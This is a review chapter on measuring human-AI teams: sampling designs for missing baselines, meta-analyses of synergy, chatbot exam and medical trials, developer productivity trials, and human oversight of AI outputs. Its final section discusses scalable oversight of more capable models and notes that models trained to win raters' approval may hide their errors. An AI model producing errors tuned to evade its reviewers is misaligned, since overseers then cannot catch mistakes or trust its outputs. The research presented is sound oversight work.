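An organisation that has adopted a joint workflow sees only the pair's results, not how the person or the AI would have done alone. Khosravi and Huo call these two unseen results missing baselines. A hospital can recover one by replaying the task, either by having a radiologist who hasn't seen the AI's answer read the image unaided or by having the AI process it with nobody involved. Replaying every task both ways would be expensive, especially where the human baseline requires a senior engineer or a specialist doctor.

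Their method, TEAM-DESIGN, chooses which tasks to replay. It serves a single decision, whether to keep the joint workflow. The margins that the hospital requires become two thresholds, δ_H for the uplift and δ_A for the gain over the AI alone. It might want an uplift of at least 2 points to justify the software, and a gain of at least 3 points over the AI alone to justify the radiologist's time. For each comparison it then calculates a cautious estimate:

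L = estimated gain − 1.645 × s / √n

Here s is the standard deviation of the estimated gain on a single task and n is the number of tasks. If the sample were large and the true gain no larger than the threshold, L would exceed the threshold at most 5% of the time. The hospital keeps the workflow only if L_H > δ_H and L_A > δ_A.

Because both tests must succeed, running two doesn't add opportunities for a false positive as it normally would. If the pair is no better than the AI alone, a false positive requires the comparison with the AI to pass its threshold by chance. The probability of that is at most 5%, regardless of the other test's result.

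### Replaying at random and correcting for it

The hospital could save money by replaying mainly the cases that are hardest to predict, but a plain average of those replays would be wrong. Suppose 80 of 100 images are easy and 20 are hard. The hospital replays each easy image with a probability of 1/8 and each hard one with a probability of 1/2, which gives 10 of each. The radiologist working alone gets 8 of the 10 easy images and 3 of the 10 hard ones right. Her raw score on the replays is 11 out of 20, or 55%.

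The hospital can correct for this by weighting each result by 1 divided by its probability of selection. Each easy replay stands for 8 images and each hard one for 2, so her corrected total is 8 × 8 + 3 × 2 = 70 out of 100. If the pair scored 80, the uplift is 10, compared with 25 without the correction. This works only if a random draw decides each replay and the hospital records the probabilities. If a supervisor picks the interesting cases, the correct weights are unknown.

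Khosravi and Huo combine this weighting with a prediction. First, a pilot runs a separate set of tasks all three ways. From the pilot they estimate m, the expected result of the missing baseline on a given kind of task. The gain on one task is then

t − m − (r / q) × (y − m)

where t is the pair's result, q is the probability of a replay, r is 1 if the replay took place and 0 if it didn't, and y is the result of the replay. Take an easy image that the pair read correctly, with m = 0.8 and q = 1/8. Without a replay, the estimated uplift is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. If there is a replay and the radiologist is right, it is 0.2 − 8 × 0.2 = −1.4. If she is wrong, it is 0.2 + 8 × 0.8 = 6.6.

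These values average out correctly, though each looks absurd on its own. For an image she would have read correctly alone, the value is 0.2 with probability 7/8 and −1.4 with probability 1/8, so the average is 0, which is the true gain. For an image she would have misread, the average is 1. A bad prediction makes the estimate noisier but doesn't bias it.

### Where the replays go

The remaining choice is the probability q for each task and each baseline. TEAM-DESIGN sets it to

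q = √( λ × s² / (η × d² × c) )

with a floor above zero and a ceiling of 1. In this formula s² is the expected squared error of the prediction, so unpredictable cases get more replays. The cost of a replay is c, and quadrupling it halves the probability. The gap between the estimated gain and its threshold is d, and a comparison close to its threshold gets more replays because it takes more evidence to settle. A search finds the remaining two numbers: η makes the plan fit the budget, and λ divides the effort between the two baselines.

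The aim is to make the harder comparison as easy as possible, since extra evidence on the easier one can't make up for too little on the harder one. Khosravi and Huo prove that the square-root rule solves this problem exactly.

In an invented example, a pilot suggests that a pair beats the radiologist alone by 10 percentage points and the AI alone by 5, and both thresholds are zero. All replays cost the same, and the budget allows one for every two images. For each comparison, the variance of the estimated gain is 0.1 + 0.2/q. The number of images needed for an 80% chance that both tests succeed is about 8.56 times the variance divided by the squared gain.

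| Plan | Images with a human replay | Images with an AI replay | Images needed | Replays needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replay everything | 100% | 100% | 1,030 | 2,060 |
| Equal split | 25% | 25% | 3,080 | 1,540 |
| TEAM-DESIGN | 9% | 41% | 2,010 | 1,000 |

The comparison with the AI has a gap half as large as the other comparison, so it would need four times the evidence if both were equally noisy. Assigning most replays to this comparison reduces the number of replays by about a third compared with an equal split, and by half compared with replaying everything. The larger number of images adds no work, because the department reads them anyway.

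Another reading by an AI is often much cheaper than another reading by a radiologist, so the hospital would run the AI on nearly every image. The hard part would be deciding which images a second radiologist should read.

### Six clinical settings

Some studies, including the chest X-ray and melanoma studies that Khosravi and Huo reanalysed, need no replays because they already contain all three results for every case. Their six settings cover 8,723 judgements, scored on the 0-to-1 scale for probability estimates described earlier. Standard errors are in parentheses.

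| Setting | Uplift (T − H) | Gain over the AI alone (T − A) | Judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays without patient history (design 2) | +0.0056 (0.0026) | −0.0175 (0.0055) | 1,980 |
| Chest X-rays plus patient history (design 2) | +0.0024 (0.0031) | −0.0143 (0.0063) | 1,977 |
| Chest X-rays without patient history (design 3) | +0.0185 (0.0073) | −0.0246 (0.0091) | 875 |
| Chest X-rays plus patient history (design 3) | +0.0106 (0.0076) | −0.0157 (0.0073) | 875 |
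| Melanoma, AI without explanations | +0.0836 (0.0107) | −0.0206 (0.0108) | 1,508 |
| Melanoma, AI with explanations | +0.0713 (0.0107) | −0.0328 (0.0108) | 1,508 |

Four of the six uplifts are distinguishable from zero by the one-sided 95% standard. The exceptions are the two chest X-ray settings in which clinicians had the patient's history. All six shortfalls against the AI meet the same standard. The effect of the choice of comparison is clearest in the melanoma study, where the uplifts are by far the largest but the pair still falls short of the AI. Explanations from the AI didn't close the gap.

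The six settings come from only two studies, so they are not six independent confirmations. Some clinicians saw the same case more than once, and the first viewing may have affected the second judgement. The scoring rule heavily penalises misplaced confidence, with a clinician who is certain and wrong scoring zero, so the AI's lead may partly reflect better probability estimates rather than more correct diagnoses. The clinicians were also reading cases for research, whereas in a working hospital they know more about the patient and the consequences are real.

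### When simpler sampling does better

Khosravi and Huo compared TEAM-DESIGN with Neyman allocation, a long-established method that also favours unpredictable and cheap measurements but ignores how close each gain is to its threshold. They simulated thousands of evaluations with known true gains and counted how often each method led to the conclusion that the pair beat both alternatives.

| Simulated situation | TEAM-DESIGN | Neyman allocation |
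|---|---|---|
| One comparison much harder to settle | 77.1% | 65.1% |
| The same, with human replays five times as expensive | 57.9% | 54.1% |
| The same, with human replays ten times as expensive | 37.6% | 37.0% |
| Both comparisons about equally hard | 39.1% | 44.4% |
| Pair no better than the human alone (false claims) | 3.6% | 4.6% |

TEAM-DESIGN is clearly better in the first row and worse in the fourth. When both comparisons are equally hard, there is no imbalance to exploit, and the method treats chance differences in the pilot as if they were real. Its advantage also nearly disappears when human replays are very expensive, because the budget buys too few of them to reallocate.

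In a test closer to real conditions, Khosravi and Huo kept the cases, readers and costs of the chest X-ray study but shifted the average results so that the pair beat the human by 0.08 and the AI by only 0.01. With a fifth of the budget for full replay, TEAM-DESIGN estimated the smaller gain more accurately than Neyman allocation, with a typical error of 0.0104 compared with 0.0157, but that error is still about as large as the gain. The greater accuracy didn't lead to more correct decisions. Across 36 combinations of budget and minimum replay rate, TEAM-DESIGN reached the right conclusion more often in 10 and less often in 25. Even with every case replayed, both tests succeeded in only 9% of runs, so the evaluation pool of about 656 readings was too small for any method.

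The comparison also leaves out the replays needed for the pilot. In the main simulations, the pilot ran 500 tasks all three ways, which took 1,000 replays. TEAM-DESIGN then allocated a budget of 1,200 replays, an average of 0.4 for each of 3,000 tasks. Neyman allocation needs a pilot too, so the ranking of the two methods does not change, but an organisation would have to run nearly twice as many replays as the budget suggests. If the pilot shows that both gains are about equally far from their thresholds, the simpler method is the better choice for the rest.

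## What happens when people and AI are measured together

More than a hundred experiments have measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people did better with AI than without it, but the pair did worse than whichever of the two did better alone. Nearly all of these experiments used AI systems that are now long out of date. Newer studies with chatbots and coding agents have found results ranging from large gains to a slowdown.

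### The average of 106 experiments

Vaccaro and colleagues searched 5,126 papers and kept the 74 that met their criteria, which included reporting all three scores. The papers describe 106 experiments and 370 results, on tasks as different as classifying images, predicting house prices and writing code.

Some experiments counted correct answers, while others counted errors or rated quality. To average the results, Vaccaro and colleagues converted each one to Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, with a small correction for small samples. The standard deviation measures how widely individual scores spread. A g of 1 means the pair's average score was one standard deviation higher than the average it was compared with.

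Human-AI pairs scored lower than the better of the human alone and the AI alone (g = −0.23, 95% interval −0.39 to −0.07), but higher than humans alone (g = +0.64, 95% interval 0.53 to 0.74). Because g is measured in standard deviations, if radiologists' scores have a standard deviation of 8 points, pairs would score about 2 points below the better member and about 5 points above the unaided radiologist. If scores follow a bell curve, a pair at +0.64 does better than roughly 74% of people working alone.

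The average is a poor guide to any single workplace. Vaccaro and colleagues estimate that nearly 98% of the variation in the synergy results reflects real differences between experiments rather than chance. Comparing a pair with its better member is also slightly biased against the pair. When a radiologist and an AI are equally good, the higher of their two measured scores tends to be the one that benefited more from chance, so a pair that is as good as both will look a little worse. This bias matters when the two members are close in ability, but it can't account for the large losses when the AI is clearly better.

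### Who is better alone, and at what

| Experiments | g against the better of the two | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Human better alone | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| AI better alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| Deciding between fixed options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Creating something | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |

The pair tends to outperform either member alone when the human is stronger, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI is stronger. Yet people gain the most over their own unaided score in the experiments where the AI is stronger (g = +0.74). A trial that measured only this uplift would therefore look most successful where the pair, on average, does worse than the AI alone.

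A theoretical result helps explain the losses. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other* (2026) reports that Peng and colleagues have shown that synergy is generally impossible if the rule for combining two answers uses only each member's overall accuracy. In the X-ray example, someone who knows only the two overall scores should always side with the AI, so the pair can only match it. To beat the AI, the pair needs information about the individual image, such as whether it might show a kind of fracture that the AI often misses. A person who is weak at the task is less likely to have such information, which fits Vaccaro and colleagues' explanation of the pattern.

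The contrast between deciding and creating rests on less evidence. Only 34 of the results came from creation tasks, and their average could be zero. Still, pairs did better at creating than at deciding, and that difference was statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that creative work includes routine parts, such as filling in the standard sections of a document, that a person can leave to the AI. In most decision experiments, by contrast, the human and the AI each judged the whole case, and the human then picked an answer.

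Splitting the work in advance might avoid that contest, but only three of the experiments tried it. Their four results averaged +0.22, with an interval from −0.42 to 0.87, which is too wide to show whether splitting the work helps or hurts. In MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together*, Malone recommends redesigning the whole process instead of just dividing up subtasks between people and AI.

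### Whether people could learn when to trust the AI

Vaccaro and colleagues also found that having the AI explain its answers or state its confidence made no significant difference. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) re-examined the same 74 papers and offered a reason. In the typical study, participants came for one session, had no practice, judged about 30 cases and never found out which answers were correct. A radiologist in that position cannot learn that the AI is reliable on wrists and poor on thumbs, however clearly it explains its answers.

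Ten of the 74 studies did tell participants the correct answer after each case in at least some conditions. Berger and colleagues compared their results with the rest, again measuring g against the better of the two:

| | Without the correct answers | With the correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| All studies | −0.17 (−0.37 to 0.00) | +0.12 (−0.28 to 0.34) |
| Studies where the AI gave explanations | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) | +0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) |

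Explanations seem to be associated with losses when people can't check them and perhaps with gains when they can, which would make their average effect appear to be about zero. When the AI gave no explanations, feedback made no clear difference.

This idea is promising but not yet established. The +0.30 estimate comes from 24 results, and its interval includes zero. No study assigned feedback at random, so the ten that provided it may differ from the others in ways that matter more than feedback. The direction of the effect stayed the same when Berger and colleagues checked the study characteristics coded in the original review, but they call for experiments that vary the feedback itself. Most of the studies also reported a single average over all cases, which would hide any improvement towards the end. In three studies where Berger and colleagues could follow individual cases, participants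 learned to side with a better AI when they had useful signals.

A hospital could not always supply such feedback. A radiologist may hear weeks later, or never, whether a doubtful shadow was a fracture.

### An exam taken with a chatbot

MMLU is a multiple-choice exam that developers have long used to compare language models. In *ChatBench*, Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025) turned 396 MMLU questions into conversations. They recruited 650 people online, who answered a few questions alone and then others with a chatbot, earning ten cents for each correct answer. The chatbot was either GPT-4o or the much weaker Llama-3.1-8b. The researchers also tested each model alone, asking it every question 50 times.

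The table shows the percentage of correct answers. The two groups of people differ because each participant worked with only one of the models.

| Subject | People alone | With GPT-4o | GPT-4o alone | People alone | With Llama | Llama alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary mathematics | 78 | 92 | 99 | 81 | 86 | 88 |
| High-school mathematics | 41 | 70 | 85 | 45 | 62 | 64 |
| College mathematics | 28 | 52 | 73 | 40 | 46 | 41 |
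| Conceptual physics | 55 | 84 | 97 | 46 | 67 | 62 |
| Moral scenarios | 73 | 79 | 72 | 79 | 72 | 49 |

With GPT-4o, people improved a great deal in mathematics and physics but still scored well below the model alone. With Llama, they roughly matched the model in those subjects and scored slightly higher in two, by margins that chance could explain. These results are for participants who used the chatbot from the start. Those who first had to attempt each question unaided scored within 6 points of them.

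The choice of model mattered much less once a person was involved. Tested without a user, GPT-4o beat Llama by 25 points on average. People using GPT-4o beat those using Llama by 9 points if they used the chatbot from the start, and by 5 if they answered on their own first. A company that compares models by their solo scores could easily overestimate the benefit of paying for a more expensive one.

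ChatBench also shows how much A, the model's score on its own, depends on the format of the exam. Many leaderboards make the model reply with a single letter, without writing out any working. In that format, with a few worked examples in the prompt, GPT-4o scored 49% on high-school mathematics instead of 85%. A researcher who used the 49% would report clear synergy, because people alone scored 41% and the pair scored 70%, but the pair's score is 15 points below the model's 85%.

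To explain the lost points, Chang and colleagues examined more than 300 conversations in which the user ended up with a wrong answer to a question that GPT-4o always answered correctly by itself. GPT-4o had given the correct answer in only 36% of those conversations. In 43% it gave no clear answer, and in 21% it gave a wrong one. So people sometimes rejected a correct answer, but more often they never received one, typically because they had asked a related question that left something out. Only 34% of all conversations in the study followed the pattern that the exam assumes, in which the user states the question almost exactly, the model answers and the user submits that answer.

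The interface contributed to this loss because participants could not copy and paste the question. Chang and colleagues wanted to imitate someone who has a question in mind but no text to paste. The loss would probably be smaller for a student who could paste a homework question from the screen.

People corrected some of the model's mistakes. On questions that the models almost never solved alone but the pair did, the model had produced the correct answer in nearly half of the conversations, so the user's way of asking had helped. In the rest, the user reached the correct answer even though the chatbot hadn't produced it. Among people who answered before chatting, 54% of wrong answers became right after the chat, while 10% of right answers became wrong.

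### Members of the public with medical questions

The results are far less encouraging for medical advice. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in the UK short descriptions of a health problem, written as if the participant had it. Participants chose what to do, on a scale from self-care to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they had in mind. Three groups each used a different language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly search engines and trusted websites such as the National Health Service's. Doctors had agreed on the right answers beforehand.

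| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone, average of the three models | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People with an AI | under 34.5% in every group | under 44.2% in every group |
| Control group | about 47% | not significantly different from people with an AI |

The 47% is calculated from the published odds ratio. The odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high in the control group as among the people with an AI. On the choice of care, 43% of all responses were correct, compared with the 20% expected from guessing.

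The conversations lost information both before and after the AI gave its advice. When the models received the full description, they named a relevant condition about 95% of the time. When a participant described the problem, a relevant condition came up in about 69% of conversations, and at most 34.5% of final answers included one.

Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16, the user's first message contained only part of the necessary information, and in 7 of those the user mentioned further symptoms later. The models also made mistakes. Two people described the symptoms of the same kind of brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but one was told to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

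The loss at the other end of the conversation arose because the models usually suggested more than one condition and participants had to choose among them. The models suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation on average, of which 34% were correct. Participants listed 1.33, of which 38.7% were correct, so they chose only slightly better than at random. The scoring probably widens the gap between participants and the AI alone, because an answer counts as correct if any listed condition matches, which favours longer lists.

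Neither of the cheaper tests, exam questions and simulated patients, would have shown how poorly people did with the models. The models mostly passed exam questions on the same conditions, sometimes scoring above 80% where people using them scored below 20%. Simulated patients did better than people, and their results on each scenario were of little use for predicting how people would do.

This trial alone does not show that chatbots make people worse at judging their health. The control group could use the internet, so the trial compares a chatbot with a search engine rather than with no help. The participants also weren't ill, and someone with a real headache knows more about it than a written description can convey. Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024 and leave open whether newer models' higher exam scores would mean better results for the people using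 them.

### Ability alone and ability with an AI

The same chatbot helps some people more than others. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, Riedl and Weidmann analysed 667 participants who solved reasoning problems with and without AI, and measured each person's ability alone separately from their ability with the AI.

A plain comparison of scores would confuse ability with luck in the questions, since some people get easier ones. Riedl and Weidmann used item response theory, a standard method in educational testing that estimates the difficulty of every question and the ability of every person at the same time. In its simplest form, the chance of a correct answer is

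p = σ(θ − b)

where θ is the person's ability, b is the difficulty of the question, and σ is the same logistic function as in METR's time horizon. A person whose ability is one unit above the difficulty has a 73% chance. For the questions answered with AI, the model has a second ability for each person, κ, and a term for the ability of the AI.

*Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) reports a test of whether the ability to work with an AI (κ) is separate from general ability (θ). The model with two separate abilities fitted better than the model with one, by 50.9 (standard error 10.2) on a scale that measures how well a model predicts new answers. The difference is five standard errors, so the two abilities are distinct, though they may well be related.

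People who gained more on questions that the AI could solve also tended to gain more on questions that it couldn't, with a correlation of 0.80. This suggests that κ doesn't just measure willingness to copy. If it did, people with a high κ should gain only on questions that the AI could solve.

Working with GPT-4o raised people's performance by 29 percentage points, and working with Llama-3.1-8b raised it by 23. Both figures measure uplift, because they compare the pair with people alone, though Riedl and Weidmann call this synergy. The gains were larger on difficult problems. The most able people still got the best results with AI, but the less able gained the most, partly because they had more room to improve. A person who already gets 90% can gain no more than 10 points.

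The trait associated with a high κ was theory of mind, the ability to work out what someone else knows. It predicted how well people did with the AI, but not how well they did alone. This fits the medical conversations, in which many users left out something the model needed. It is uncertain whether people who lack the trait gain anything from AI. For a theory-of-mind score of zero, the estimated benefit is −0.07, with an interval from −0.84 to 0.70.

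This study probably shouldn't count as separate confirmation of ChatBench. It used the same two models and a similar number of people, so the data may overlap.

### Programmers who know their own code

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known workplace trial, which METR ran between February and June 2025. Sixteen developers submitted 246 real tasks from software projects they had worked on for five years on average. METR randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI. When AI was allowed, most developers used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

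Before the study, the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they thought it had cut it by 20%. It had in fact increased their time by 19%, with a 95% interval from 2% to 39%. The interval barely excludes zero, so the size of the slowdown is uncertain, but the gap of nearly 40 points between belief and measurement is a serious problem for anyone who evaluates AI tools by asking the staff.

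METR started a second trial in August 2025, with 10 of the original developers, 47 new ones and more than 800 tasks. In February, METR (2026) reported that the original developers now took 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and the new ones 4% less (15% less to 9% more). METR considers these figures unreliable and thinks they probably understate the time saved, mainly because developers no longer wanted to work without AI.

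Some developers refused to take part because they would have had to do half their work without AI. One compared going back to working unaided to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had kept some tasks out of the trial because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One participant finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged participation too.

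If developers hold back tasks where AI helps most, a trial will understate the average time saved. Suppose a developer has 100 tasks of equal length, and AI saves 10% of the time on 50 of them and 60% on the other 50, an average of 35%. If the developer submits all of the first kind but only half of the second, the trial covers 75 tasks and the average saving falls to about 27%. The random draw still works for those 75 tasks, but it provides no information about the 25 that were held back.

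The original trial had this problem too. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant recalls not submitting tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk doing without AI. He also left out large, open-ended tasks, where he thought AI might have helped more.

Agents made it harder to measure how long tasks took. Several developers worked on something else while an agent was busy, so it was unclear how many hours to record for each task. Others said that the quality of their code, or the amount of testing and documentation, depended on whether they had AI, so a shorter time does not necessarily mean that they did the same work faster.

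METR (2026) also surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, asking separately about the speed and value of their work. An engineer who uses AI to build a data dashboard in an hour instead of a day has worked much faster, but may not have produced much value if the dashboard wasn't important. The median respondent reported working 3 times as fast and, depending on the wording of the question, producing 1.4 to 2 times as much value.

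Even the lower figures deserve suspicion. Looking back to March 2025, the median respondent estimated a gain of 1.3 times. That same month, AI was slowing down the developers in METR's trial without their noticing. The survey and the trial involved different people, so both results could be true, but METR's own staff, who knew the trial's result, gave the lowest estimates of any group surveyed. METR also looked at seven respondents who had claimed at least a tenfold increase on two or more questions. It could inspect the published work of two, and was confident that both had overstated their gains.

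### Novices in a biology laboratory

Governments want to know whether AI could help an untrained person do dangerous biological work, and written exams can't show this. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 people, most of them undergraduates with little experience of biology. Over 39 laboratory sessions, 77 could use language models and the internet, and 76 could use only the internet.

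In the group with AI, 5.2% of participants (4 people) completed the whole series of tasks, compared with 6.6% (5 people) in the group without it. The trial therefore found no sign that AI helped novices finish, but so few people finished that it doesn't rule out a benefit. The true effect could lie roughly anywhere between 9 percentage points worse and 6 points better, and the trial would more likely than not have failed to detect a doubling of the completion rate.

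Counting only complete successes makes this worse. In a hypothetical job with five independent steps, if novices have a 58% chance of getting each step right, 6.6% of them finish. If an AI raises that chance to 65%, 11.6% finish. The AI helps usefully at every step, but a trial of this size would probably not detect the difference in how many people finish.

The trial avoided the problem METR had. Only 4 of the 76 people in the internet group reported using AI tools, and excluding them did not change any of the conclusions. Unlike METR's programmers, the novices did not have to give up a habit of working with AI.

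A much smaller pilot, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025), pointed the other way. Ten novices attempted a harmless three-day exercise. On the first attempt, 3 of the 5 with ChatGPT o1 finished, compared with 1 of the 5 with only the internet. After a second attempt, the totals were 4 and 3. Specialists helped anyone who got stuck, and a difference of one or two people in groups of five could easily be due to chance.

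### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement comes from what the people without AI were allowed to use and what the researchers counted.

| Study | AI systems | People without the AI could use | What counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chang and colleagues | GPT-4o, Llama-3.1-8b | Nothing | Correct answers |
| Bean and colleagues | GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ | Search engines, health websites | Relevant condition, right level of care |
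| Becker and colleagues | Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet | Their usual tools, except AI | Time |
| METR, second trial | Coding tools of late 2025 | Their usual tools, except AI | Time |
| Biology novices | Language models of mid-2025 | The internet | Finishing the whole series |

ChatBench found that people using AI scored much higher than people with no help, while Bean and colleagues found that people using AI did worse than people who could look things up. If ChatBench participants had been given a search engine when working without AI, they would have scored higher, and the measured gain from AI would have been smaller even if GPT-4o had given the same answers.

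Skill explains part of the rest. Developers who know a project well have little to learn from an assistant that is new to it, whereas someone who solves 41% of high-school mathematics problems has a lot to gain from a model that solves 85%. However, the novices in the laboratory had the most to learn and showed no measurable gain. The nature of the task probably matters more there, because a chatbot can give a complete answer to a mathematics problem but can't carry out a laboratory procedure.

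Results also depend on how the AI gets information about the problem. In many of the older decision experiments, the AI analysed the same case that the person saw, so no information was lost through the person's description, and the pair's losses came from accepting wrong answers or rejecting right ones. In a chat, the person also has to describe the problem. Coding agents can read the files themselves, so the person has less to describe. The uplift in CentaurEval came from such a tool, though on tasks chosen so that the AI would fail when working alone.

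All of these results come from models that newer ones have since replaced. The medical trial and ChatBench are the most likely to be out of date, because a newer model might prompt the user for the missing symptom or detect that a question lacks a number. Such results can date quickly. METR's ten returning developers went from a measured slowdown to a probable speed-up within a year, although the second estimate is too uncertain to show how much they improved.

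The experiments in the meta-analysis are even older, but their pattern may hold for newer models even if the average effect changes. If people still gain most from an AI that is better than they are, but score lower with it than it does alone, then stronger models should both help people more and widen that gap. Few of the newer studies can test this prediction, because most leave out the AI's own score.

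## The human as overseer

A benchmark that tests the human as overseer scores the person's verdicts on the AI's outputs. An overseer does well by accepting right outputs and rejecting wrong ones, regardless of how many tasks are completed.

### Scoring the verdicts

Testers need two figures to measure appropriate reliance. The **hit rate** is the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer rejects, and the **false-alarm rate** is the share of sound outputs that the reviewer rejects. Ideally, the hit rate is 100% and the false-alarm rate is zero.

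Suppose an AI produces 1,000 outputs, and a reviewer catches 60% of the wrong ones and rejects 4% of the sound ones. The table shows what happens when 50 of the outputs are wrong and when, after the AI improves, only 10 are.

| | 50 wrong | 10 wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs caught | 30 | 6 |
| Wrong outputs missed | 20 | 4 |
| Sound outputs rejected | 38 | about 40 |
| Share of rejections that were justified | 44% | 13% |
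| Errors among the accepted outputs | 2.1% | 0.4% |
| Outputs read for each error caught | 33 | 167 |

The reviewer is equally skilled in both columns but must read five times as much in the second to catch each error. Whether review is worthwhile depends on what reading and mistakes cost. If reading an output costs $5, wrongly rejecting a sound one costs $20, and a missed error costs $500, reviewing the first batch prevents $15,000 in losses and costs $5,760, a net gain of $9,240. Reviewing the second prevents $3,000 in losses and costs $5,792, a net loss of about $2,800. It would break even if each missed error cost about $965, which may often be true of X-rays but rarely of product descriptions.

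This calculation keeps the hit rate at 60%, which is optimistic because someone who finds an error once in 167 outputs may well check less carefully than someone who finds one in 33.

Plain accuracy overrates someone who approves everything unread, as with the radiologist who accepted every X-ray reading. Such a person would be right on 950 outputs in the first batch, while the reviewer was right on only 942. Averaging the share of wrong outputs rejected and the share of sound outputs accepted corrects for this, giving the reviewer 78% and the person who approves everything 50%.

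The two rates also have to appear together, because a reviewer can raise the hit rate simply by rejecting more. Signal detection theory, a standard method in psychology, separates skill from strictness with the formula

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

where z converts a proportion into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations. For this reviewer, d′ is 0.25 − (−1.75), or 2.0. A laxer reviewer with the same d′, who rejects only 1% of sound outputs, would catch 37% of the errors. A stricter one who rejects 10% would catch about 76%. Telling reviewers to be more suspicious can therefore produce more catches without making them any better at spotting errors.

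Automation bias makes overseers more lax. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) describes it as the tendency to assume that a machine's solution is correct and to pay too little attention to contrary information. It lowers the hit rate and usually the false-alarm rate too, so a biased overseer can seem decisive to people whose work is sound.

### Supervising a model that knows more

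Calculating a hit rate requires knowing which outputs were wrong. This is difficult when the AI knows more than the person checking it, which is the case that worries AI safety researchers most. In 2021 Ajeya Cotra proposed a method called sandwiching to study this problem with existing models. Researchers pick a task on which a model is more capable than ordinary people but less capable than experts. The ordinary people try to get reliable work out of the model without the experts' help, and the experts judge the results only at the end.

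Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) ran a simplified version in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*. Participants could chat with the model but not retrain it, and existing answer keys replaced the experts. One group took MMLU, the multiple-choice exam that ChatBench later reused. Another answered questions about a 5,000-word story with a five-minute limit, which didn't give them time to read it.

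| | MMLU | Timed reading |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57% | 49% |
| Model alone, with its best prompting method | 66% | 67% |
| People with the model | 75% | 77% |
| Experts or untimed readers (published estimates) | 90% | 94% |

People using the model did better than either the model alone or people alone, which was encouraging, but the experiment was small. Each column comes from four people answering 100 questions per condition, after Bowman and colleagues removed a fifth person from each group for being too good at the task alone. Participants also saw the correct answer after every question, which an overseer of a more knowledgeable AI would never get to do. They were also sometimes confident when wrong. On the MMLU questions where the four participants' combined vote reached the maximum confidence of 99%, the answer was right only 81% of the time.

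It is also unclear how much of this was oversight. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that, on MMLU, participants who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to answer correctly. They suspect that many participants gave their own answer when they knew it and otherwise accepted the model's. Harder questions may also have led to longer conversations, so this isn't conclusive. But that strategy would make the team more accurate without anyone catching a model's mistake by examining its reasoning, and it would stop helping once the model could correctly answer every question the person could.

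In their own experiments, they tried to remove that advantage. In the first, 192 people answered questions on medicine, two areas of law and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They could question a GPT-3.5 model that was right on three of each person's four questions. People started at 55%, little better than guessing, and reached 71% with the model, less than the 75% they would have scored by accepting its original answer every time. Half of them had first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. This group did better on the questions the model got wrong, but its overall accuracy was not significantly higher.

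More time did not solve the problem. In the second experiment, 106 freelancers each worked through 48 questions, with about 20 minutes per question to check GPT-4's answer through online research. Half also received a list of points to investigate, written by GPT-4. Those with the list scored 73%, and those without it scored 74%. GPT-4's own answers were right 75% of the time, and ten people who did the research without seeing an AI answer scored 73%. Experts had judged only about 40% of the suggested points likely to help, so better guidance might have helped.

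The confidence ratings are more troubling than the scores because both groups became more confident in GPT-4's answer after their research, including when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, with people who expected the answer to be right taking any fact that supported part of it as support for the whole. An organisation that adds research time to its review process could make the same errors and be more certain about them.

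### Help from an AI critic

Alternatively, an AI can point out possible faults, so the person only has to judge whether each criticism is fair. According to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), Saunders and colleagues found in 2022 that larger models were better critics but also produced work that was harder to criticise. Whether critics can still find faults as models grow therefore depends on which effect is stronger. Training models to win raters' approval may make their errors even harder to see.

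A further difficulty is that a human overseer may add nothing to a stronger AI checker. CriticGPT, a model OpenAI built in 2024 to find faults in other models' output, did better than individual people, but a person working with it did no better than CriticGPT alone, as *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) notes. Human-AI pairs often show the same shortfall on other tasks when the AI is the stronger member.

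Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind relied on human judgement only where an AI checker was unsure. They tested the factual accuracy of 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models. The AI checker, which had a search engine, was right on 87.7% of them. Individual people averaged 75.1%, and the majority vote of several people reached 80.6%. The researchers ran the checker 50 times on each sentence and took the level of agreement between runs as its confidence. Where confidence was 62% or lower, they used the people's majority verdict.

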